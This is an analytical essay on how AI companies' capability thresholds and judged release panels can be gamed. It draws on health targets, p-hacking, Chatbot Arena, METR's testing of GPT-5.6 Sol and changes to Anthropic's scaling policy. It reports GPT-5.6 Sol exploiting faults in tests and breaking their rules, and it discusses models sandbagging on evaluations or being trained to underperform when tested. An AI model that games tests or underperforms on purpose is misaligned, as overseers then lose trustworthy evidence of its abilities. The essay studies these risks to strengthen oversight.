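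Hospitals could also work differently from usual while they were being measured. Doctors reported that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials measured waiting times in emergency departments. Auditors separately found that nine health organisations had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Some staff were following incorrect procedures, while others seem to have manipulated the figures deliberately.

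Avoiding the measurement probably did the most harm. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within the four-hour target. One hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, at least 25 patients lost their vision as a result.

In the studies that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed a target. These figures are rough because nobody systematically audited the data. The targets also seem to have done some good. In March 2003, almost nobody in England had waited more than a year for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10% of waiting patients in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings.

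Patient surveys suggest that emergency care improved too, though by less than hospitals claimed. In 2004–05, hospitals reported seeing 96% of emergency patients within four hours. Only 77% of patients said they had been seen that quickly, up from 69% two years earlier. A target can therefore be both gamed and useful, and an AI company's threshold might be too. The company has far fewer results to alter than an ambulance service, but it has more control over how it produces each one.

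### How to detect bunching

The spike at eight minutes is an example of bunching, an unnatural concentration of results just on the favourable side of a cut-off. Bunching also appears in economics journals, where researchers usually report a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as strong as theirs if there were no real effect. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 is "statistically significant". Abel Brodeur and colleagues collected results published between 2005 and 2011 and found them bunched just below 0.05.

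Tests for bunching rely on the assumption that results should vary smoothly across the cut-off if nobody has manipulated them, as *Evaluating Public Supports to the Investment Activities of Business Firms* (2020) explains. The caliper test, a simple check, compares the number of results in two narrow bands of equal width, one on each side of the cut-off. If the bands hold 100 results in total, each should have about 50. A split with 60 or more on the favourable side would occur by chance only about 3% of the time.

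Bunching can also have innocent causes. *Detecting p-hacking* (2019) reanalysed the results from 2005 to 2011 and found a concentration of p-values just below 0.05. Rounding could explain part of it. If a paper reports an effect of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.01, the ratio is 2, which gives a p-value of about 0.046, but the ratio before rounding could have been anywhere from 1 to 5. When the researchers corrected for rounding, only one of their tests still found clear signs of p-hacking, the practice of changing an analysis until its result is significant.

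*When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025) provides stronger evidence from a later collection. It applied a newer test to 21,740 results from 684 articles and found signs of manipulation in all four types of research it covered, regardless of how it handled rounding. But a cut-off doesn't always produce bunching. *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026) found little consistent evidence of bunching. It adds that some studies of commercial learning platforms have millions of observations, so researchers can get a significant result without manipulating anything. Similarly, a company has little reason to game a threshold that its model is far from.

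Publishing a cut-off gives people a target, but it also helps investigators know where to look for gaming. *The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking* (2022) compares researchers who try other analyses only if their preferred one misses the cut-off with researchers who run many analyses and report the strongest. The first practice is easier to detect because it leaves a visible break in the results at the cut-off, which the second can avoid while distorting the results just as much.

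These methods need many results, and AI developers produce few. If six models from different companies scored close to a shared cut-off, and all six fell on the side that allowed release, the chance of that happening by luck would be 1 in 64. That would be a good reason to investigate, though not proof of gaming. But this comparison requires the companies to use the same test and publish exact scores, which they rarely do.

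### Choosing among many versions

The best-documented case of selective reporting in AI concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Developers could also report results selectively on a test for dangerous skills, though there they would want a low score instead of a high one.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the leaderboard let some companies test many versions of a model privately without publishing all the scores. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025. The researchers found no private versions from academic laboratories.

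A company that tests more versions of a model can expect a higher best score even if the versions are equally good. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so chance could easily explain the 17-point gap. With 27 identical copies and the same margin of error, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average.

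They also submitted two versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, and nine other models scored between them. Part of that gap may be real, and a company that releases the version users prefer has improved its product in at least one way. But when a company chooses a version for its high score, that score will tend to overstate how good the model is.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases, so companies can't simply report their highest score from testing. The blogger Simon Willison objected that a company can still release whichever version scored highest. According to The Decoder, LMArena also disputed that testing several versions automatically gives an advantage.

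The size of the advantage is less certain. A summary in Singh and colleagues' paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, while the main text reports about 50 points from twenty. LMArena rejects the 100-point claim in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, arguing that the numbers behind it were unrelated to Chatbot Arena. Several of the researchers on Singh's paper work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. None of this affects the basic statistical argument, which the experiment with identical copies illustrates well.

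Developers can also train for the measure. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training material from zero to 70%, its win rate on a similar test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The extra data did little to improve its performance on the other tasks they tested.

A company could get a dangerous model under a cut-off by choosing which test results to report. Suppose the cut-off is 30 and a model can solve 34% of all hacking tasks of a certain kind. The model would score below 30 about 17% of the time on a test of 100 such tasks chosen at random. If the company ran five of these tests with different tasks and reported only the lowest score, that score would be below 30 about 61% of the time. Every published number would be genuine, like many of those published by medical researchers who switched which trial outcomes they reported.

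### A score that depends on how testers treat cheating

A model can cheat on a test without anyone at the company wanting it to, and the testers then have to decide how to score it. METR (2026) faced this problem in June when it measured the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the tests or broke their rules more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software.

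| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

If a company had promised to restrict any model with a time horizon of at least 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been below the cut-off under METR's standard method and above it under the other two. METR didn't choose its standard method to suit this model, so the result isn't evidence of gaming. But a company whose rule didn't cover cheating could have waited for the results and picked the method it preferred.

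No method of scoring cheating is clearly right for a safety test. Counting it as failure makes sense when testing whether a model can do legitimate work, but could underestimate a model that is good at finding forbidden shortcuts. Counting it as success may give the model credit for abilities it doesn't have. Leaving it out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle estimate is so uncertain. A cautious rule could require a model to stay below the cut-off under every reasonable method, and GPT-5.6 Sol would have failed that rule.

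METR considered none of the three values robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, and concluded that the model's software and research abilities weren't significantly beyond those of other leading models. It also noted that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so testers could change a score without changing the model. Models may also perform below their real ability on tests, so a dangerous model could stay under a threshold even if everyone at the company was honest.

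### The incentive not to declare a threshold crossed

The more a company would lose if a model crossed a threshold, the more reason it has to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it. Anthropic made this argument against its earlier policy, which committed it to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, summarise the company's reasoning. Crossing one of the higher thresholds would have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed it. This could have misled the public about the risk.

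This admission is useful, but Anthropic made it while defending a change that gave the company more freedom. Williams and Freund also give no example of a finding that the pressure altered. The argument is still plausible, because most capability thresholds are described in words. A company can avoid declaring one crossed by deciding that the evidence isn't strong enough yet, without falsifying a score.

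Companies have an incentive to game any threshold that has serious consequences. Removing the consequences removes much of that incentive, but also much of the protection. English ambulance services had an eight-minute target for years before the star ratings, and some missed it by a wide margin. The ratings gave them a reason to falsify their times, and probably also to send ambulances faster.

Anthropic's previous policy also had an escape clause that allowed weaker safeguards if competitors weren't using similar ones. Williams and Freund point out that invoking it would have created another bad incentive, to understate how much a model added to the existing risk. They prefer the new policy because it describes more honestly what Anthropic would do, but they worry that the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

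### Making a threshold harder to game

One remedy is to keep the test questions secret. Bevan and Hood suggest that officials explain in advance how they will assess performance, but withhold some of the details until afterwards. They compare this to speed cameras. Drivers may know where the cameras are, but not which ones are on or exactly what speed will trigger them. An AI evaluator could publish the subject, the cut-off and the scoring rules, then draw the tasks at random from a large private collection. A company would struggle to lower its model's score without making the model worse at the whole subject, which would actually reduce the risk.

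Secret questions don't stay secret for long if the developer runs the model on its own computers, because the developer can record them. Singh and colleagues note that this lets companies collect all the Chatbot Arena prompts sent to their models. The evaluator would therefore need to replace the questions regularly. Outsiders also can't check the quality of a test they can't see, though the evaluator could publish questions it no longer uses.

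Secrecy also doesn't stop a company from choosing which results to report, so an outside evaluator should do the measuring. In England, much of the performance data came from the organisations under assessment. The government wanted to show improvement too, so it had little reason to look for false figures. But an outside evaluator needs the power to publish results that the company dislikes. LMArena is independent of the developers it ranks, yet it let them test versions privately without releasing every score.

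METR had only part of this power when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had to review and approve METR's post, and could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. METR understood the review to be about protecting secrets, and the review did not lead it to change its conclusions. Still, METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

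Singh and colleagues recommend that a leaderboard permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three. An evaluator of dangerous abilities could do the same. This would reveal when a company had chosen the version with the most favorable score, although the company could still practice on its own similar tests before submitting a model.

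Evaluators can also re-test released models at random, without warning and using new tasks. This would help to reveal whether the company had trained the model on the original questions or submitted a different version from the one it released. In 2002, auditors made spot checks at 41 English health organisations and found reporting errors at 19, including deliberate misreporting at three. Bevan and Hood add that inspectors who visit in person often get useful tips from staff.

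Re-testing only some releases can still be a deterrent if the penalty is large enough. Suppose an evaluator re-tests one release in four and always detects gaming. A company that games the test gains *g* if it gets away with it and loses *P* if it doesn't. On average, it does worse by gaming when:

*P* / 4 > 3*g* / 4, or *P* > 3*g*

The penalty for gaming has to be more than three times the gain, or more than seven times if the evaluator detects gaming only half the time. Even a large penalty comes too late if people have already downloaded a dangerous model, so a company should re-test the most worrying models before release.

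The remaining option is to replace one cut-off with several, each with a smaller consequence. Suppose that restricting a model costs a company $90 million in lost sales. If all the restrictions begin at 30 solved tasks, a company whose model solves exactly 30 can save $90 million by making it fail one of them. If a third of the restrictions begin at 20 tasks, another third at 30 and the rest at 40, doing this saves only $30 million. But more models will be close to a cut-off, and a model that solves 30 tasks may be released with too few restrictions because the last third don't apply until 40.

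Additional cut-offs can also cover what the original one left out. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* reports that less urgent patients, who had no target, sometimes waited several hours for an ambulance. When reviewers redesigned the system, they also changed the target for the most urgent calls to measure when the right vehicle arrived, with a new limit of seven minutes.

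## Gaming a judged panel

English ambulance managers knew exactly which number they had to reach. Under a judged panel, a team that wants its model released faces several indicators and no published cut-off. This should reduce gaming if several indicators are harder to fake than one, the team doesn't know how much each indicator counts, and the judges don't share the team's interest in the result. When a developer judges its own model, the judges often do share that interest.

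### The cost of faking several indicators

Suppose a team wants to lower its model's danger score by 5 points without making the model any safer. Large changes are harder to hide than small ones, so suppose also that the effort needed to fake an indicator is the square of the number of points the team takes off it. If the company uses one indicator, faking it takes 5², or 25, units of effort. If the company averages four indicators, the team has to take off 20 points in total. The easiest way is to take 5 points off each, which requires 4 × 25, or 100, units of effort, four times as much as with one indicator.

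But one of the four indicators may be easier to fake than the others, such as a questionnaire that the team fills in itself. If faking it takes a twentieth of the effort, the team would take about 17 points off the questionnaire and about 1 point off each of the others, using about 17 units of effort in total. That is less than the 25 units needed to fake a single good test. Averaging a good test with a weak indicator can therefore make a company's decision easier to game than using the test alone. The company can avoid this by holding back any model that scores too high on even one indicator.

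A single action can also move several indicators at once. If engineers trained a model to do badly whenever it detected a test, its scores on all the capability tests would fall together, so faking four results would take little more work than faking one.

American law schools show that people will game several indicators if the reward is large enough. The magazine *U.S. News* ranks the schools with a published formula. In 2013, the formula gave 40% of the weight to reputation, 25% to selectivity, 20% to graduates' jobs and 15% to resources. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, describe how schools responded with tactics that each targeted a different part of the formula. Some admitted fewer full-time students to raise the median test score, created jobs for their own graduates to improve the employment figures, and heavily advertised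 their professors' research to the magazine.

### Effort goes to what counts

People can also distort a measure without faking anything, by working on what it covers and neglecting the rest. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the example of paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect this to make teachers work harder, while critics expect teachers to spend more time on the basic skills that are tested and less on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which aren't.

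In the main version of the model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the burden on the worker depends only on the total effort. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of measured output. Raising the bonus for one task makes an hour on that task earn the worker more than an hour on any other, so the worker moves time away from the other tasks. If one of those tasks is important but impossible to measure, the employer may do best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus, even though it could measure the other tasks well.

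A safety team with 40 hours left before a release faces a similar choice. It can train the model to refuse the kinds of requests that appear in the tests, or look for dangers that nobody has thought to test. If the release depends only on the test scores, the team has a reason to spend all 40 hours on that training. The training may make the model somewhat safer, but the unknown dangers remain.

This is a good argument for a panel, because more indicators cover more of the work, and a judge can credit a useful discovery that no indicator measures. But some work will always remain unmeasured. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing jobs so that one person does the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another does the rest, with weak ones. At an AI developer, the people looking for unknown dangers would then get no bonus when the model comes out on time.

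### When hidden weights help

If the team doesn't know how much each indicator counts, it can't be sure which to concentrate on. Ederer and colleagues examine whether this uncertainty reduces gaming. In their model, an employer wants balanced effort on two tasks, but only the worker knows which is easier. The employer can publish the weight of each task, or it can choose at random between two pay formulas, one favouring each task, without telling the worker which applies.

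Suppose a team has 10 days to divide between biological and cyber safety. It earns 1 point for each day on biology and 1.1 for each day on cyber, which it finds slightly easier. If the company has announced that it will average the two scores, the team does best by spending every day on cyber. It then scores 11 on cyber and 0 on biology, an average of 5.5, whereas an even split would give 5.5 and 5, an average of 5.25.

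Now suppose the company will toss a coin and count only one of the two scores. A team that spends every day on cyber gets either 11 points or nothing, while a team that splits its time gets either 5.5 or 5. The averages are the same as before, but a team that dislikes risk will give up a quarter of a point on average to avoid the chance of getting nothing. The company gets balanced effort without having to know which task the team finds easier.

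Hiding the weights exposes the worker to more risk, which the employer has to pay for. Ederer and colleagues prove that some transparent contract is better than the hidden one if the worker doesn't privately know which task is easier, if the worker is not risk-averse enough to work on both tasks, or if the employer has little need for balanced effort. Hidden weights work best when the worker only slightly prefers one task and strongly dislikes risk.

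A release decision meets some of these conditions. The team usually knows better than the judges which indicators it can improve with little effort, and the company needs it to address every serious danger. It is less clear how much the team dislikes risk. Engineers who expect a large reward from a release might accept a fair chance of failure, in which case hidden weights wouldn't change much.

The judges also need to keep the weights hidden. Ederer and colleagues find that a scheme works in much the same way if the employer chooses the weights afterwards, which is close to what a judged panel does. But people who have worked together through several releases may know quite well what impresses those in charge.

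### Why a judge should commit to weights

Even an honest judge can make a mistake by weighing the evidence in whatever way seems best once it arrives. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) explains why, using a model in which people can distort the information that goes into a score. For example, borrowers can spread their spending over several credit cards to look less indebted.

Each measure that the scorer sees is the person's true level plus a distortion *d*. If each point on the measure raises the person's outcome by a weight *w*, and distortion has a cost of *d*²/(2*δ*), where *δ* is the person's ability to distort, the most profitable distortion is:

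*d* = *w* × *δ*

People therefore distort a measure more if it counts for more or if they are good at distorting it. If everyone were equally good at it, the scorer could subtract the same amount from every result and recover the true levels. Suppose instead that one borrower has a true level of 50 and a *δ* of 20, while another has a true level of 60 and can't distort the measure. With a weight of 0.5, the first borrower adds 10 points, and both appear to be at 60. With a weight of 0.25, the first adds only 5 and appears to be at 55, so the scorer can tell them apart.

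When a lender gives a measure less weight, borrowers have less reason to distort it, so it becomes more informative. A lender who is free to change the weight will then want to raise it. Borrowers can predict this, so they distort the measure anyway. The lender can prevent this only by committing beforehand to give the measure less weight than will seem right later. Frankel and Kartik recommend the same kind of commitment in *Improving Information*.

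When a score combines several measures, Ball finds that the most accurate score generally gives some of them less weight than they seem to deserve, to discourage distortion, and gives others more, to keep the score right on average. The scorer loses less information to distortion when it can commit to more. It loses the least if it can bind the final decision, more if it can bind only the score, and the most if the decision-maker sees all the measures and is free to interpret them.

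The risk of gaming is a serious objection to the judged panel, because its members are usually free to interpret the measures. If they find a staff survey persuasive, they will probably rely on it, so anyone who wants a particular decision has a reason to influence the survey. A panel could commit to treating the survey cautiously, but it would have to keep that commitment even when the answers looked convincing.

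Ball also shows that random weights can't make this kind of score more accurate. This is compatible with the case for hidden weights because the people in Ball's model don't mind risk, so uncertainty alone doesn't discourage them. Ball's scorer also wants accurate predictions, while the employer in the other model wants balanced effort.

### A field test in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested a similar idea with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Digital lenders in Kenya decide whom to lend to partly by how people use their phones, and some borrowers have learned to exploit this. The researchers cite a news report of a swindler who used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's secret rules over several months, then took $30,000 in a day.

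The researchers couldn't lend money themselves, so they built an app that recorded phone use and paid people according to what it predicted about them. In some weeks, participants received the same payment whatever they did, which showed how they normally behaved. In other weeks, the app paid them to change one behaviour, for instance 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. This showed how easy each behaviour was to manipulate. The number of texts people sent responded 49 times as strongly to payment as the number of people they called during working hours.

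The researchers then made two kinds of rule to predict characteristics such as income. The standard rule used whichever behaviours predicted best in normal weeks. The robust rule used the weights expected to predict best once people responded to the payments. The table gives the weights for income from the 2020 version of the study, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*. The second column shows how hard each behaviour was to manipulate, and the others show how many cents each additional call or text added to the person's payment.

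| Behaviour | Cost of manipulation | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing calls | 0.591 | 0.625 | 0.542 |
| Outgoing texts | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Incoming texts | 0.038 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Evening texts | 0.058 | 0 | −0.121 |

The robust rule kept most of the weight on outgoing calls, which were relatively hard to manipulate, and removed nearly three-quarters of the weight on outgoing texts, which were easy to manipulate. On data from normal weeks, its typical error across all the characteristics was $3.75, compared with $3.70 for the standard rule.

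In the final stage, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings if they used their phones like someone with a high income or some other characteristic. The researchers randomly assigned each person a standard or a robust rule, and either showed them the weights or kept the weights secret. Publishing the weights made the standard rules perform 23% worse and the robust rules 9.3% worse, with wide margins of error of roughly 12 and 8 percentage points either way, respectively.

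Secrecy also seems to have made gaming harder. People who knew only that they should act like high earners tended to make fewer calls and send more texts, the opposite of what the rule rewarded. Those who saw the rule's weights tended to change their behavior in the direction it rewarded. Both responses were too noisy to be sure of.

These rules predicted poorly to begin with, since phone use explained only about 3% of the differences in income. The researchers also had almost 8,000 weekly records to estimate how people would respond, far more than any AI developer will get from its releases. A developer could still ask experts which indicators would be easiest to fake. In the Kenya study, the researchers asked 177 people, including academics and online workers, to predict how participants would respond to the payments. These forecasters underestimated how hard the behaviours were to manipulate,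 but their estimates correlated at 0.75 with the measured difficulty.

The experiment is encouraging for mechanical rules with several indicators, because it shows that a designer can publish such a rule and still limit the damage from gaming. However, the researchers wanted accurate predictions, and the people they were judging had no authority over them. A rule that withstands gaming by the people being judged can still fail if the people applying it want the wrong answer.

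### When the judges have a favourite

Judges can game a panel by changing their minds about which parts of the evidence matter. Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) showed in *Constructed Criteria* how this can happen in hiring. In three studies, participants assessed men and women for jobs that fit a gender stereotype. For one job, police chief, the applicants were either streetwise or well educated. Participants' views of the applicants' strengths didn't depend on gender, but they decided that the job required whatever strengths the applicant of the preferred gender had. They therefore considered education more important when the man was the educated one.

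The discrimination disappeared when participants committed to their criteria before learning the applicants' gender, which suggests that the freedom to redefine the criteria was partly responsible for the bias. *Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) reports six studies that found a related pattern. People who favoured someone because of that person's social group justified the choice with more acceptable criteria, and so appeared unbiased.

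None of these experiments involved an executive deciding on a product, so they don't show how strong the effect would be in an AI company. It might well be stronger, since executives have much more at stake than people assessing imaginary applicants. Committing to criteria beforehand might also help less. Participants in the hiring studies didn't know whom their criteria would favour, whereas executives who have followed a model through training can often guess which indicators will look good.

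Extra indicators make a panel harder for the team to fake, but they also help a judge who wants to justify a particular decision. In the earlier example, each of five independent tests flags 80% of dangerous models. If the company has named one test beforehand, that test will clear a dangerous model 20% of the time. If the judges can decide afterwards which test is most meaningful, they need only one reassuring result, and the chance that at least one of the five will clear the model is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

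Such judges don't have to be dishonest. Any one of the five tests might be the most informative, and a careful person could write a sensible paragraph defending that choice. To tell whether the result influenced the choice, an outsider would have to know what the judges thought of the test before they saw its result.

Judges can also choose which evidence to recheck, as Anthropic did when it followed up only the worrying answers to its survey on Opus 4.6. Rechecking only worrying answers tends to make the overall result more reassuring, even if every correction is right.

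### Pressure from above

Leaders may want a particular result even when the people who produce it don't. World Bank leaders were accused of this over the Doing Business index, which ranked 190 economies by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. The index averaged scores for ten areas of regulation with equal weights, so the final calculation involved no judgement, but staff used judgement in deciding what data went into it.

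In September 2021, the law firm WilmerHale reported to the Bank's board on irregularities in the index. In a draft of the 2018 edition, China had fallen from 78th place to 85th. According to the report, staff considered changing the method, for instance by including Hong Kong's results or using only China's best-performing city. They eventually changed some of the data on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes, and China finished 78th again. The Bank was negotiating a capital increase at the time and wanted China's support.

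WilmerHale concluded that the staff had made the changes under pressure from aides to the Bank's president, from its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, and from one of her advisers. Georgieva, who had since become head of the International Monetary Fund, rejected the findings about her role and said she had only wanted the data to be accurate. Shanta Devarajan, who had overseen the index at the time, said she had never pressured him to change it. The Fund's executive board reviewed the matter and kept Georgieva in her post, saying the evidence did not conclusively show she had acted improperly. The World Bank discontinued the index.

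The disagreement over Georgieva's role shows why this kind of pressure is hard to prove. It is reasonable for a leader to ask staff to check a surprising result, and staff should correct any errors they find. But these checks can bias the results if leaders ask for them mainly when they dislike a result. Suppose a country's data contain ten errors in its favour and ten against it. If staff look only for the errors against it, every correction will be accurate, but the country's score will still end up too high.

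Fixed weights didn't prevent any of this, and a fixed cut-off wouldn't have either. An AI company's leaders could similarly ask for another round of tests, a different scoring method or a closer look at one bad result, without asking anyone to change the conclusion. If the company uses a judged panel, its leaders can also choose the panel's members and let them know what conclusion the leaders hope for.

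### Who does the gaming

Which method is easier to game depends on who wants to game it.

| Who games the decision | Fixed threshold | Judged panel |
|---|---|---|
| The team that built the model | Knows the test and the cut-off, and has to change only one score | Has to change several indicators, perhaps without knowing their weights |
| The people who make the decision | Have to break the rule or rewrite it, which leaves a trace if the rule is public and dated | Can change how much each piece of evidence counts, perhaps without noticing |
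| The leaders above them | Can influence the choice of test, the data and the scoring | Can influence all of these and also the judges |

A panel has the advantage over the team if its indicators are hard to fake and its judges are independent. An outside evaluator or a regulator could be independent because it would have no product to sell. It could also keep how it weights the indicators secret from the developer more easily than a colleague could.

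The fixed threshold has the advantage when the deciders want the release. This case probably fits AI developers better, because the people who build the model, judge it and run the company all work for the same employer. Under the Anthropic policy described earlier, the chief executive was one of the two people who made the determination, so the judges were not separate from the leadership. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is more separate from the leadership, but the leadership can reject its recommendations.

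Neither method offers much protection against leaders who control the test, the data and the people who interpret them. A threshold at least forces them to act before they know exactly what result they will need, or to change a written rule later. With a panel, they can wait for the results and then argue about what the results mean.

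## Whether a threshold binds when it is reached

Rewriting a threshold leaves a trace, but it still frees a company from a rule it no longer wants to follow. A company usually sets a threshold when its models are well below it, so it gives up very little at the time by promising to stop there. Keeping the promise is harder once its models reach the threshold, and anyone who relies on it has to guess whether the company will stop.

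### Promises that are best to make but not to keep

Economists call this problem time inconsistency. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set it out in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), using a flood plain as one example. The government doesn't want anyone to build there, so it announces that it won't pay for flood defences. But once the houses exist, protecting them is better than letting them flood. People foresee this and build anyway, and the government pays for the defences.

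Inflation works in a similar way. Suppose a central bank dislikes inflation but gains from surprising people with it, because firms hire more workers for a while. If π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation that people expect, both in per cent, the bank's costs might be:

cost = π²/2 − 2(π − πᵉ)

If people believe a promise of zero inflation, the bank does best by breaking it. Inflation of 2% then produces a loss of −2, which is a gain, while keeping the promise produces a loss of 0. But people can work this out, so they expect 2%. The bank still does best by choosing 2%, but this surprises nobody and the loss is 2. The bank would be better off if it could not break its promise.

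An AI developer gains trust from staff, customers and governments as soon as it promises to pause if it reaches a threshold before its safeguards are ready. It bears the cost of pausing only if that happens, perhaps with competitors close behind. If it considers only its own interests, it will keep the promise when pausing costs less than breaking its word. If a pause costs $100 million a week and a broken promise would cost $1 billion in lost trust, the developer will pause for up to ten weeks, but not for a year. Its competitors can make the same estimate, so they have little reason to plan on a long pause.

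In these examples, the temptation to break the promise was predictable from the start. A decision-maker may also drop a rule because of something it couldn't have known when it made the rule. Two central banks faced that choice in 2014, when they abandoned unemployment thresholds.

### The central banks' unemployment thresholds

The Bank of England had kept its interest rate at 0.5% since March 2009 and wanted households and firms to borrow without fearing an early rise. On 7 August 2013, it said it would not raise the rate at least until unemployment, then 7.8%, had fallen to 7%. It listed three exceptions: a forecast of inflation at 2.5% or more in 18 to 24 months, a loss of public confidence that inflation would stay low, and a threat to financial stability. The Bank expected unemployment to take about three years to reach 7%.

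By January 2014, the published unemployment rate was already 7.1%. Firms had hired many more people than the Bank expected, while output per worker had hardly grown. On 12 February, the Bank replaced the 7% threshold with a judgement about how much spare capacity the economy had, which it put at 1 to 1.5% of national output. It would base this judgement on a broad set of indicators, including wages, productivity, working hours and surveys of firms. Figures published in April showed unemployment below 7%. The Bank kept its interest rate at 0.5% until August 2016, then cut it.

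The US Federal Reserve had introduced a similar threshold in December 2012, when unemployment was 7.7%. It expected to keep its rate near zero at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5%, provided inflation remained under control. In December 2013, it added that the rate would probably stay there until well after unemployment fell below 6.5%. It dropped the threshold in March 2014, with unemployment at 6.7%, and said it would consider a wide range of information instead. One member of its committee, Narayana Kocherlakota, dissented because he thought the new wording weakened the Fed's commitment to getting inflation back up to 2%. The Fed did not raise its rate until December 2015, when unemployment was 5%.

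Neither bank broke its promise by keeping rates low after unemployment reached its threshold, because both had promised only to keep them low until then. The Bank of England had said from the beginning that reaching 7% wouldn't automatically lead to a rise. Kydland and Prescott's theory predicts that a central bank that promises low rates to encourage spending will be tempted to raise them once the economy recovers, but both banks did the opposite and kept them low for longer. The Bank of England had also learned that unemployment could fall quickly while the economy still had room to grow. British inflation fell to around zero in 2015, which fits that view, though cheaper oil was a large part of the reason.

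The best evidence that the Bank of England learned something is that it made the change in response to a surprise, and that the change did not free it from something it had found burdensome. Still, people lost a number they could check for themselves. In June 2014, a member of Parliament compared the Bank to an "unreliable boyfriend" after its governor, Mark Carney, had given mixed signals about when interest rates would rise.

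The comparison with AI is limited because an AI developer often runs the tests itself and loses sales if it withholds a release. In the British case, a separate statistical office measured unemployment, and nobody on the Bank's committee stood to profit greatly from the decision.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, the company defined levels of model ability and the safeguards for each, and committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, report that the company described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection.

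The first version of Anthropic's policy had a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer who was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. The second version had a much broader exception. Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if a competitor had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. If it did, it would also put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

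Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of the changes, and the table lists the main ones. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) was still current in mid-November.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Set levels of ability, safeguards for each, and a pause if they weren't ready |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Broadened the exception for competitors and allowed six months between rounds of tests instead of three |
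| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Split the threshold for automated AI research in two |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excluded more kinds of insider from the threats its security had to withstand |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Dropped the implied pause, merged the research thresholds and added Risk Reports |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarified the research threshold and confirmed that Anthropic could still choose to pause |
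| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Current when Anthropic declared the research threshold met |

Some of the early changes followed small failures to comply. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it had completed one round of tests three days late, and that some of its tests hadn't used basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It responded to the late tests by doubling the interval between tests, arguing that rushing makes them worse. The argument is reasonable and the breach was minor, but Anthropic still relaxed the rule after failing to meet it.

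Version 2.2, which narrowed the security standard's requirement to defend against insiders, is harder to assess. Anthropic called the revision minor, and few companies could defend themselves against a sophisticated insider. But Anthropic made the change just eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard.

### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. Security strong enough to stop a government from stealing a model, which the old policy required at higher levels, is now only a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards, which it could relax if competitors did less. It now starts from weaker ones and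 will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

The old policy had two thresholds for automated AI research, the entry-level researcher threshold that Anthropic had applied to Claude Opus 4.6 and a higher one for models that could dramatically speed up progress. Version 3.0 kept only the higher threshold, which it defined as compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. If a model had crossed the lower threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Anthropic no longer promises to do that at either threshold.

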